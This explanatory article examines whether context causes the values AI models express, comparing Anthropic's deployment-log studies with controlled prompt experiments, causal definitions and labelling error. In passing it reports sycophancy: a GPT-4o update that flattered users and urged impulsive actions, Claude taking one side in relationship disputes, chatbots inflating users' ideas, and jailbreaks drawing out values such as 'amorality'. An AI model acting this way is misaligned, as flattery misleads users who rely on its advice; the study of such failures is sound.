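# Does context change the values an AI model expresses? Evidence from deployment logs and from controlled prompt experiments

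## What does it mean to say that context changed the values a model expressed?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. People use these assistants to write code and essays, and also to ask for advice about a job, an illness or a quarrel. Giving advice requires putting some considerations ahead of others, and the same model may advise caution in one conversation and offer encouragement in the next.

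Some researchers study these shifts by looking for patterns in records of real use. Others edit prompts, the texts that go into a model, and observe how the answers change. People tend to summarize both kinds of result by saying that context changes the values a model expresses. But context may not be the cause of a pattern in the records, and it can have effects that leave no visible pattern there.

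*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) found that Claude expressed the value "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often when users asked for relationship advice. This finding will serve as the running example. Did the request for relationship advice cause Claude to express that value more often?

An *expressed value* is a consideration about what is good or what someone ought to do, such as honesty or caution, that a model's response states or shows. For example, a response states a value when it tells the user that couples need healthy boundaries, and shows the same value when it suggests, without naming any principle, that each partner keep one evening a week free. The definition covers only the text of the response, so counting expressed values won't settle whether a model holds values inwardly.

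A *context feature* is a describable property of a conversation or its setting, such as the task, the language, the values the user has stated, or the system prompt (the instructions a company places before the user's messages). In the running example, the feature is that the user wants relationship advice.

A *deployment log* is a record of conversations between real users and a released model. Companies often share only aggregated statistics from their logs, but researchers can obtain the text of a few collections. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used two of these to study how users react when a model refuses a request. A *log analysis* looks for associations in a log without changing anything. In a *controlled prompt experiment*, researchers set a context feature themselves and compare the model's responses. For the value of healthy boundaries, a log analysis would count how often it appears in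 conversations with and without a request for relationship advice. In an experiment, researchers might write two versions of a prompt, one in which the user complains that a flatmate reads their messages and one in which a romantic partner does, and run each version many times.

### Association, intervention and explanation

Someone who says that asking for relationship advice makes a model talk about healthy boundaries could mean any of three things. The association claim is that the model expresses this value more often in conversations where people ask for relationship advice than in others. The intervention claim is that changing a given prompt to ask for relationship advice would make the model more likely to express the value. The explanation claim is that one particular response mentions healthy boundaries because the user asked for relationship advice.

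Let X = 1 if the conversation has the context feature and X = 0 if it does not. Let Y = 1 if the response expresses healthy boundaries and Y = 0 if it does not. Y is a property of the whole response. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, argue for defining effects on properties of whole texts, such as whether a text is about politics, because questions about language models rarely concern individual tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's text.

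The association claim then reads

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) > P(Y = 1 | X = 0).

The vertical bar means "given that we observe". To estimate the left-hand side, an analyst picks out the logged conversations in which users asked for relationship advice and computes the share whose responses express the value. The intervention claim reads

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) > P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)).

*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines the do-expression as the probability that an outcome would occur if someone enforced the condition uniformly over the population. Here the population is a set of prompts, and enforcing X = 1 means making every prompt a request for relationship advice, including those whose writers wanted something else.

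The two quantities can point in opposite directions. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example in which aspirin halves five-year mortality, but doctors prescribe it mostly to people at high risk of dying from heart disease. In the records, patients on aspirin die one and a half times as often as everyone else. The association is real, but withholding aspirin because of it would be a bad mistake.

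The size of an effect needs one more idea, that of *potential outcomes*. For each prompt, write Y(1) for the outcome if the prompt has the feature and Y(0) for the outcome if it lacks it. The *average effect* is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over a stated set of prompts. It equals P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), so it is the change in how often the model expresses the value when somebody switches the feature on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flatmate prompt draws a mention of healthy boundaries in 10 runs out of 100 and the partner version in 40 out of 100. The effect for that prompt is 0.3. Averaging such differences over all the prompts in the set gives the average effect.

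An average effect can hide large differences between individual cases. *Causal Inference* describes an imaginary family of twenty in which a heart transplant would kill six people, save six others, and make no difference to the remaining eight. The average effect is zero, although the transplant determines whether twelve people live. The effect of a change in context can also vary from prompt to prompt. Park and Zhou point out that adding "Answer in a politically neutral tone" to a prompt matters a great deal if the rest of the prompt is about politics and hardly at all otherwise. A reported average effect therefore means little unless we know which prompts were included.

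The claim that context changed the values a model expressed also needs a definite comparison. The same textbook calls "the causal effect of aspirin" meaningless until someone specifies the dose, the duration and the alternative. Similarly, relationship advice could be compared with advice about a flatmate or with a request for a soup recipe. The comparison with the recipe request would almost certainly show a larger difference, mostly because recipe requests rarely raise questions about boundaries.

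### Running the same prompt again

Doctors can never observe both potential outcomes for one patient, who either gets a transplant or doesn't. Trials therefore assign treatment at random, which makes the treated and untreated groups comparable on average. With a language model, researchers can run both versions of a prompt, so each prompt serves as its own comparison. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), researchers classified each prompt as polite or non-polite, wrote a counterpart with the opposite tone, sent both to GPT-4-Turbo and measured the length of the responses.

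The first run also doesn't affect the second, because a language model, unlike a person who hears the same question twice, has no internal memory that lasts from one run to the next. Products that seem to remember their users add stored text to the next input, and researchers can include that text or leave it out. To repeat a run, they need the same model version, the same settings and the whole original input, and logs don't always include these. LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the collections that Kireyev used, comes from a website where users could adjust the temperature, a setting that governs how random the output is, but the site did not record what they chose.

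A model can also respond differently to the same input. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and in ordinary use the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kireyev found exact duplicates of a prompt that the same model refused in one conversation and answered in another. We would therefore learn almost nothing from one run each of the flatmate and partner prompts, because we want to compare probability distributions over responses and each run is a single draw from one of them. The invented difference of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.18 with ten runs of each prompt and about 0.06 with 100.

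Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, explains what a "what if" question means for a language model. The full input, W, is the root variable, which nothing else in the causal model influences. The language model draws each new token from a distribution that depends on all the tokens before it, including the whole input, and the response is the resulting sequence. Suppose the model received input w and produced some response. According to Beckers, we can find out what it might have produced if the input had been w* by running the model on w*. The possible responses follow the distribution P(response | W = w*), regardless of how the model responded to w. The proof relies on the fact that every token depends on the entire input. When the input changes, every token is drawn from a distribution that the original run didn't sample, so the original run provides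 no information about the new draws.

A useful consequence follows for the full input, where observing and intervening take the same form:

P(Y | W = w) = P(Y | do(W = w)).

Given the complete input of a logged conversation, a model would produce the same distribution of responses whether a user or a researcher had typed it, so the gap between association and intervention must have another source.

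The explanation claim is harder to define, because different approaches give different probabilities. Suppose a response to the partner prompt mentions healthy boundaries. Would the mention have been missing if the user had written about a flatmate? On Beckers's account, we answer with a fresh run of the flatmate prompt, so the mention would have been missing with probability 0.9. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, whose rival approach Beckers discusses, in effect keep the original random draw and change only the prompt, using a sampling method that favours outcomes close to the actual one. If we treat the mention as a single yes-or-no draw, their approach implies that any draw that omits the phrase for a partner also omits it for a flatmate. The 10 runs in 100 that mention boundaries for the flatmate must then all be among the 40 that do so for the partner. The mention would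 therefore have disappeared in 30 of those 40 runs, a probability of 0.75.

So the same model and the same two frequencies give 0.9 on one account and 0.75 on the other. Beckers shows that if one treats the sampler as a hidden deterministic mechanism, the observed frequencies are sometimes compatible with any answer from 0 to 1. Beckers prefers the fresh run because modelling the real sampler faithfully would make the answer depend on trivia such as the time of day that seeded its random numbers. That seems right for most purposes, but it is a choice about what the question means, and evidence from logs or experiments can't settle it. Anyone who writes that a model gave a particular answer *because* of a feature should specify what they are holding fixed. The association and intervention claims don't depend on that choice.

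### How a user's type reaches the response

*User type* here means any lasting difference between groups of users, such as profession, expertise, purpose or region, that affects what they write and which model they choose. Because a model has access only to its input, and not to the user, user type can affect the values expressed only by changing the input or which model receives it.

The most obvious way users can affect a model's response is through their wording. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) notes that users may reveal their identity through syntax or word choice, or state it outright. The input also includes earlier messages in the conversation and custom instructions, which a user writes once and the service adds to every chat. Stored memory works in much the same way. In the experiments of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), it is a one-paragraph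 profile of the user, placed in the system prompt. The system prompt can also differ between products. A nurse may use a model through a hospital's software and a student may use the same model through a phone app, each with its own instructions. Only the choice of model affects the response without changing the input, since two models can respond differently to the same text.

Stored memory can have a sizeable effect on a model's answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and then compared how several models answered requests for personal advice with and without context from those conversations. Adding a memory profile of the student raised the rate of overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1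 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that belonged to no participant, so merely having a history can change the answers, and some of the effect may not depend on personal details.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that models first work out who the user is and then adjust their answers. The researchers appended questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to thousands of real conversation histories and compared three models' answers across groups of users. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual histories. The topic of the earlier conversation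 predicted the answers better than the user's demographics did. When the researchers asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer demographics from the conversations, it did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. The study measured advice, not expressed values, but it suggests that user type may affect a model's answers because different groups write about different topics and the model responds to the topics.

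In the resulting causal graph, user type affects the response only through the full input and the choice of model. The labelled feature, "relationship advice", has an arrow coming into it from the full input and none going out, because a person or another language model added the label afterwards and the model that wrote the response never received it. The part of the input that the label describes can still affect the response.

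That part never arrives alone. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) makes the split explicit by writing the outcome as a function of a target feature, everything else in the text and some independent noise. The effect of the feature is then a comparison between two texts that differ in the feature and in nothing else. Logs contain few such pairs. What an analyst computes from a log is

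P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | W = w) · P(W = w | X = 1),

with the sum running over all possible inputs w. For a single model, each of the terms P(Y = 1 | W = w) is causal in the sense that Beckers established. The weights P(W = w | X = 1) are not under anybody's control. They reflect whatever else people happen to write when they ask for relationship advice. Such messages may be longer than average, or more distressed, or more likely to mention children, and they may follow an hour of earlier conversation. Moving from X = 0 to X = 1 in a log changes all of that at once, and this is where association and intervention come apart. Experimenters face a milder version of the difficulty, because, as *Compared to What?* (2026) observes, even a one-word edit to a prompt shifts other properties of the text along with the intended one.

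A *confounder* influences both the context feature and the expressed value, so it can create an association between them even when the feature has no effect on the value. User type is an obvious candidate. To avoid confounding, according to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), unrecorded attributes must have the same distribution with the feature as without it among users who are alike on everything recorded. Pearl warns that no statistical method can check this from the log alone, so an analyst has to assume something about what causes what.

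## How are values and contexts linked in deployment logs?

The finding about healthy boundaries comes from a random sample of 700,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, drew the sample from conversations that people with free and Pro accounts held between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the responses in 91% of the sampled conversations.

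The researchers used *labeller models*, language models that read conversations and record which values and context features they contain, instead of reading these conversations themselves. The labeller models were also versions of Claude.

### From conversations to labels

Many conversations give a model little room to express values. For example, its answer to "What is the capital of France?" should be the same whatever values it prioritizes. One labeller model therefore rated every conversation on a four-level scale from purely objective to purely subjective, and the researchers kept the two most subjective levels. That left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. "Should I change careers?" counts as purely subjective, and a question about how to structure software counts as mostly subjective, so the filter kept many technical conversations. Unless otherwise stated, the study's percentages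 are shares of these subjective conversations.

For each remaining conversation, the labeller models recorded:

- the values that Claude's responses stated or showed, as phrases of one to four words
- the values that the user stated outright
- the response type, meaning how far Claude supported, reframed or resisted the user's values
- the task.

The labeller models had no list of values to choose from, so they could record values that no researcher had thought of. Huang and colleagues demonstrate the prompts on a conversation from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A user demanded proof that Islamic law forbids foreign exchange trading. The assistant set out both scholarly views and recommended asking a qualified scholar. The labeller model recorded the assistant's values as epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. It recorded the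 user's values as religious conviction and adherence to Islamic law, and classed the response as neutral acknowledgment.

To protect users' privacy, the labeller model applied a stricter standard to them than to Claude and did not count values they only implied. It found an average of 4.0 values per conversation for Claude and 1.48 for the user, and it found no user values in 54.9% of conversations. Presumably many of the users in those conversations had values they didn't state.

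This process yielded 3,307 distinct values for Claude. The researchers converted each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together, and grouped nearby phrases with k-means clustering. A language model proposed names for the groups and assigned each value to one of them, and the researchers corrected the names by hand. Repeating these steps produced 266 clusters, then 26, then five. The researchers had chosen the number of top-level categories in advance, so it is not a finding about Claude. Practical values accounted for 31.4% of all value expressions, epistemic values (those about knowledge and reasoning) for 22.2%, social values for 21.4%, protective values for 13.9% and personal values for 11.1%.

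### The adjusted residual

To see which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues tabulated how often each pair occurred. Raw counts alone would be misleading. Claude expressed helpfulness in 23.4% of conversations, so helpfulness would appear often in relationship advice even if the two were unrelated.

The *adjusted residual* is a standardized measure of how far an observed count lies from the count we would expect if the value and the task were unrelated:

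r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p_row)(1 − p_column)).

O is the observed count, and E is the expected count, which equals the row total times the column total, divided by the number of observations. p_row and p_column are the shares of all observations that fall in that row and that column. The denominator is roughly how much O would typically vary by chance, so r is the difference between O and E in standard deviations.

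Suppose, with invented numbers, that a table holds 100,000 observations. Some value appears 1,000 times and some task 2,000 times. If they were unrelated, we would expect them to coincide 1,000 × 2,000 / 100,000 = 20 times. They actually coincide 60 times, which gives

r = (60 − 20) / √(20 × 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 9.1.

If there were only a tenth as much data, with the same proportions, the expected count would be 2 and the observed count 6. The value would still appear with the task three times as often as expected, but r would fall to about 2.9, below the 4.33 that Huang and colleagues required for significance.

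A weak association between a common value and a common task can also have a higher residual than a strong association between rare ones. If the value appears in 20,000 of the same 100,000 observations and the task in 10,000, we would expect them to appear together 2,000 times by chance. If they appear together 2,400 times, the excess is only 20%, but r is about 10.5, higher than for the threefold excess. The residual therefore measures the strength of the evidence that an association exists, but does not directly measure its size.

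Huang and colleagues report a residual of 24.55 for "historical accuracy" in analyses of controversial historical events and 20.73 for "creative collaboration" in science fiction writing, and conclude that the association with historical accuracy is stronger. But the figures show only that chance is an even less plausible explanation for historical accuracy. Creative collaboration could still have the larger ratio of observed to expected counts. Residuals were a sensible choice because raw percentages ignore how common a value is overall and odds ratios become unstable when counts are small. They are a good way to screen thousands of pairs of values and contexts, but a reader who wants to know how much a value's frequency changes with context also needs the frequencies.

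### Which values went with which contexts

Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" when giving relationship advice, "human agency" when discussing technology ethics, and "intellectual humility" in philosophical discussions about whether AI systems are conscious. When users asked for marketing copy for beauty products, it disproportionately expressed "expertise", "safety first" and "ethical marketing".

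The associations with users' own values were often larger in residual terms. Where users expressed efficiency, Claude did too, with a residual of 271.38. That is eleven times the figure for historical accuracy, but it doesn't follow that the effect is eleven times as big. Published frequencies give a better idea of the size:

| Value | Share of all subjective conversations in which Claude expressed it | Share when the user also expressed it | Ratio |
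|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 69.1% | 3.0 |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 54.8% | 3.1 |
| Clarity | 16.6% | about 49% | 3.0 |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | about 37% | 5.5 |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | about 43% | 7.2 |

Huang and colleagues report the conditional shares for professionalism and transparency. Each of the other three is the share of conversations in which both sides expressed the value, divided by the share in which the user did. Efficiency has a smaller ratio than authenticity, despite its very large residual.

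These differences are large, but some may reflect little more than Claude doing what the user wanted. In a second WildChat example, a user asked for shorter product titles for a shopping website. The labeller model recorded clarity, conciseness and efficiency as the user's values. After the assistant shortened the titles, the labeller model recorded its values as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. The labeller model had been instructed to look for places where the assistant helped the user achieve their values, so carrying out the request was enough to produce a match. The labels also apply to whole conversations and don't record who expressed a value first. Huang and colleagues assume that the influence runs mostly from user to model, because the user speaks first and the assistant has a supporting role. That is plausible, but in a long conversation a user may also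 pick up a word that Claude introduced.

Claude sometimes expressed values opposed to the user's. When users expressed "deception" as a value, Claude disproportionately expressed "ethical integrity", "harm prevention" and "honesty". Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations, mildly supported them in 14.5%, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. In 35.7% of conversations, the labeller model found no user values to respond to. Of the remaining conversations, Claude strongly supported the user's values in about 44% and strongly resisted them in about 5%.

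The researchers also measured *value mirroring*, in which the same value appears on both sides of a conversation. Where the user expressed a value, Claude mirrored it in 20.1% of conversations that the labeller model had classed as strong or mild support, 15.3% of those classed as reframing, and 1.2% of those classed as strong resistance. This pattern is unsurprising, because the labelling prompt defined strong resistance as promoting opposing values or refusing a request. Mirroring and response type both describe Claude's response, so the gap between 20.1% and 1.2% doesn't show how often a user's values would have changed that response. The counts also don't distinguish good mirroring from bad. Huang and colleagues say in their plain-language summary that repeating a user's value can be empathetic or can be "pure sycophancy", and that the results don't make clear which cases are which.

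A few values appeared in almost every kind of conversation. The researchers identified them by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a value's frequency across contexts, divided by its mean), where a lower figure means a steadier value. Across tasks, the steadiest were "transparency" (1.23), "helpfulness" (1.30) and "thoroughness" (1.42). The April 2025 preprint by Huang and colleagues also reports that the steadiest across users' stated values were "helpfulness" (5.43), "professionalism" (5.55) and "transparency" (5.73). These values are steady only compared with others, since even transparency's standard deviation across tasks is larger than its mean.

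Huang and colleagues note that the steadiest values are also the most common ones. Chance may explain part of this pattern. Three quarters of Claude's values occur less than 0.04% of the time. A value with a true rate of exactly 0.04% in every task would appear, on average, 0.2 times in a task with 500 conversations. Most such tasks would have no occurrences and a few would have one or two, which alone would give a coefficient of variation of about 2.2. For a value with helpfulness's rate of 23.4%, chance would contribute only about 0.08. So a rare value can look highly dependent on context even when it isn't.

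### Why only two attributes at a time

The study ran on Clio, a system that Anthropic built to analyse conversations without exposing them to its staff (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic or language. Clio converts one of these attributes into embeddings and clusters them. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right category.

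Clio has four safeguards to protect users' privacy. The model that summarizes each conversation has instructions to leave out private information. Clio then discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes the clusters also has instructions to leave out private information, and another model then reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain it. The threshold on cluster size also removes rare behaviour from the results, which is a drawback for research.

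The more important drawback is that analysts see only statistics about clusters, not the attributes of individual conversations. With a spreadsheet that listed the task, the user's values and Claude's values for each conversation, they could count any combination. By default, Clio gave Huang and colleagues counts only for pairs of attributes, such as Claude's values by task or Claude's values by user values.

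Huang and colleagues report that users expressed deception as a value overwhelmingly in tasks where they were trying to get around Claude's safeguards and obtain harmful or explicit content. Claude may have expressed harm prevention because of what these users said they valued, or because of what they were trying to obtain. An analyst could separate the two explanations by comparing conversations that share a task but differ in whether the user expressed deception. Tables that pair two attributes don't contain this comparison, which needs the task, the user's values and Claude's values together.

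Claude was disproportionately likely both to resist and to strongly support users who expressed the value "creative freedom". The researchers suggest that this difference depends on context, since some users invoke creative freedom to obtain violent content while others want a more fulfilling career. Their explanation is reasonable, but testing it would require counts for each combination of user value, response type and task.

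The researchers worked around this limit for the mirroring figures. They drew a second sample of 1.5 million conversations, of which 641,900 were subjective, sorted them by response type, and ran the rest of the analysis separately within each type. This let them analyze three attributes together but required a new run. Holding task, topic, language and user values constant in this way would require a separate run for every combination, and many of the resulting clusters would fall below Clio's minimum size.

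### Values nobody thought to test

Logs can nevertheless reveal values that researchers would not have thought to test. In an experiment, researchers choose the prompts and usually decide in advance which values to look for. Tamkin and colleagues make the same point about the tests developers run before releasing a model, which can find only the problems people think to look for. Few researchers would have thought to include gambling in a study of AI values, yet in the logs, the odds of Claude expressing "responsible gambling" were about 490 times as high when it mildly resisted what a user wanted as in other kinds of response. An odds ratio that large usually rests on small counts, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the finding is still a useful suggestion for what to test next.

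Claude also expressed values in the logs that Anthropic had tried to train out of it, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Most of these appeared in about 0.01% of subjective conversations, or roughly 30 of the 308,210. Huang and colleagues think the most likely explanation is jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They passed the cases to Anthropic's safety teams.

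The random sample lets researchers estimate how often real users provoke Claude into resisting them. Claude resisted strongly in 3% of subjective conversations that week. A researcher who wrote 100 provocative prompts might see Claude resist most of them and could describe its behaviour under provocation in detail, but could not estimate from those prompts how often such provocation occurs in real use.

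Data from real use can reveal a shift in the values a model expresses only if somebody measures those values. Prepared tests can also miss such a shift, as an episode at OpenAI shows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison (2025), a software blogger, quotes the company's admission that its offline evaluations had "generally looked good". Before the launch, a small number of users had also tried the new version in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Those tests measured whether people liked the model, and people may well like a model that flatters them.

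### Later log studies

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed more than two attributes at once. Its researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks. The conversations date from two weeks in May 2026, according to the news site The Decoder. They came in equal numbers from three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or about 5,000 for each combination of model and language. The researchers then looked for groups of values that tend to occur together and arranged them along four axes, including one from warmth to rigour. When they compared languages, they controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

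Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with polite language, humour and affirmation of the user's ideas. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. The Anthropic researchers suggest that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of its quality. This is a claim about the effect of changing only the language. The controls make it more credible than a simple comparison of languages would, but they account only for what the labels record, and conversations with the same task, topic and stated values can still differ a good deal.

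The largest difference the study reports between models is a lean towards caution in Opus 4.7, which is 0.24 standard deviations from the average of all conversations. If positions on the axis followed a normal distribution, about 59% of that model's conversations would fall on the cautious side of the average, compared with 50% if there were no lean. All four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Sampling equally from 20 languages makes comparisons between languages more precise, but unlike the random sample from 2025, this one doesn't show how often each value occurs in ordinary use.

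Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) bears more directly on relationship advice because it examines sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users excessively. From a million Claude.ai conversations in March and April 2026, filtered to unique users, it identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as far as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

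The 2025 finding about healthy boundaries may be less reassuring than it looks, because a count of expressed values doesn't measure whether the advice was good. A response that tells a user to set firmer boundaries with a partner expresses that value, but it can also endorse the user's account uncritically. The two studies covered different models and used different labels, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

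Anthropic's researchers pointed to pushback from users as a driver of the higher sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, and users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. A rough calculation suggests that this difference in pushback explains little of the gap. If pushback adds nine percentage points to the sycophancy rate wherever it occurs, six extra points of pushback would raise that rate by about half a point, but the rate for relationships is 16 points above the overall figure. To explain the rest, pushback would need to have a much larger effect in relationship conversations, or something else about those conversations must raise the rate.

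All of these analyses of Claude come from Anthropic, the company that trains it. Anthropic has since allowed research groups at Stanford, at Oxford and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to run their own privacy-preserving studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each, and has released the aggregate data. Other researchers collect logs directly from users, which lets them work with the actual text. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used such logs and found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for example by telling someone that an idea could be worth billions. That figure is a share of messages, in conversations studied because of delusional spirals, so it can't be compared with the 9% of guidance conversations in Anthropic's sample and is weak evidence of how chatbots treat users in general.

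## Can the value labels be trusted equally in every context?

Huang and colleagues measured how often a labeller model recorded "healthy boundaries", which can differ from how often Claude expressed it. Controlled prompt experiments usually rely on labeller models too, because the experiments produce more responses than people can read. All labellers make mistakes. If the error rates are the same in every context, the mistakes mostly make real differences between contexts look smaller. If the error rates differ, the labels can show a difference where none exists.

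### How errors can imitate an effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model expresses healthy boundaries in 10% of its responses about flatmates and 10% of its responses about partners. The labeller finds 90% of the true cases in both contexts. It also raises false alarms, in 2% of the flatmate responses that don't express the value and 8% of the partner responses that don't, perhaps because the phrase is so common in writing about couples. The rate that researchers observe is

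observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f,

where p is the true rate, s is the share of true cases found and f is the false-alarm rate. For flatmates this gives 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%, and for partners 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 16.2%. The difference of 5.4 points consists entirely of labelling error.

With equal numbers of responses in each context, this labeller is right 94.5% of the time, which most researchers would consider good. Collecting more data wouldn't remove the false association. With 10,000 responses per context, its adjusted residual would be about 11, far above the threshold of 4.33 that Huang and colleagues used.

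Rare values are the most vulnerable to labeling errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when a category is rare, false alarms cause most of the bias in its measured rate. Most of Claude's values are very rare. If a value's true rate were 0.04% in every context, one extra false alarm per 2,500 conversations in one context would double the value's observed rate there.

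A labeller that misses more cases in one group than in another can similarly distort a comparison between them. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug study in which a labeller reads 10,000 patients' notes for signs of an adverse reaction. The true effect of the drug was 1.0 on their scale. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other labellers were more accurate but missed reactions unevenly, and their estimates were further from the true effect. One was 93.6% accurate, missed 25% of the reactions among treated patients and 1% among the others, and gave 0.37. The other was 93.8% accurate, missed reactions mostly among untreated patients, and gave 1.43.

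### What a check of 80 conversations can detect

Huang and colleagues had six reviewers check the labeller model's output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers considered which values they would have recorded, then judged whether the model had covered them and whether its reasoning was sensible. They agreed with the model on Claude's values in 98.8% of conversations, on users' values in 93.8%, and on the response type in 90.0%.

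These are good figures for overall accuracy, but they can't show whether errors differ between contexts. The study sorted tasks into 30 broad categories, so 80 conversations average fewer than three per category. At the study's average of 4.0 values per conversation, they would contain about 320 value labels, so at least nine in ten of the 3,307 values would not appear at all. Even if all 80 had come from the two contexts in the invented example, we would expect about one false alarm for flatmates and three for partners, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling those false-alarm rates apart reliably would take about 200 responses in each context that don't express the value. Conversations that people choose to submit as feedback may also differ from the rest.

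The reviewers could see the labels they were judging, which probably made agreement easier. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use develops, had two researchers label 300 WildChat conversations without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels. They recorded whether the assistant had completed the user's task, and agreed with GPT-4o-mini in only 52% and 39% of cases. The sample contained equal numbers of conversations with each GPT-4o-mini label. The researchers estimate that agreement across the whole collection would be 72% and 81%, but those overall figures alone would not have shown how much poorer agreement was on the less common labels.

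Huang and colleagues did not test whether their reviewers agreed with one another, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This omission matters because people often see different values in the same text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate the values expressed in social media posts. The average rank correlation was 0.201 between two people and 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o. Rank correlation is a strict measure, since small changes in a rating can reorder the whole list, but the disagreement wasn't entirely random. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

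A labeller's score is easier to interpret when we know how well people agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On one set of categories, agreement between the labeller and a human expert was 0.52, nearly as high as the 0.54 between two human experts. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the 98.8% figure reflects easily recognized values or lenient reviewers.

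### Where the errors may differ

The value labels are clearly less reliable for text that a model writes on request. If a user asks for a prayer, the labeller may record "religious devotion" as Claude's value. Huang and colleagues raise this example and note that it is debatable whether the value belongs to Claude. The devotion does appear in the response, but finding that Claude expresses devotion when it writes prayers is close to a tautology. Similarly, the values that Claude expressed in beauty marketing may partly describe the advertisements. The labeller also tended to record "strong support" too often when users asked for persuasive text such as social media posts, so comparisons of support between writing tasks and advice are less reliable than the overall 90.0% suggests.

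The labeller sees the context as well as the response. Suppose one user asks Claude about a flatmate and another asks about a partner, and Claude tells both, "Explain that your messages are private." A labeller that chooses its own phrases might record "privacy" in the first case and "healthy boundaries" in the second. The count of "healthy boundaries" would then differ between the two contexts even though Claude gave the same advice in both.

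Several experiments suggest that value labels may not be equally trustworthy in every context. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements. The models largely agreed when the prompt named no source, but agreed much less when it attributed the statement to another model or to a person of a given nationality. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found that adding an image changed the labels models gave to a sentence, even when the prompt told them to ignore the image. However, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that irrelevant information barely changed the accuracy of most models that judge safety. These findings are compatible because overall accuracy can stay the same while individual labels change in both directions.

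When the labeller takes the user's values and Claude's values from the same transcript, a single misreading can put the same value on both sides and look like mirroring. Such misreadings probably can't explain the largest associations. For example, Claude expressed professionalism about three times as often when the user did. Misreadings alone could produce that difference only if about 60% of the user labels for professionalism were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' 93.8% agreement. For rarer values, a few shared misreadings could matter much more.

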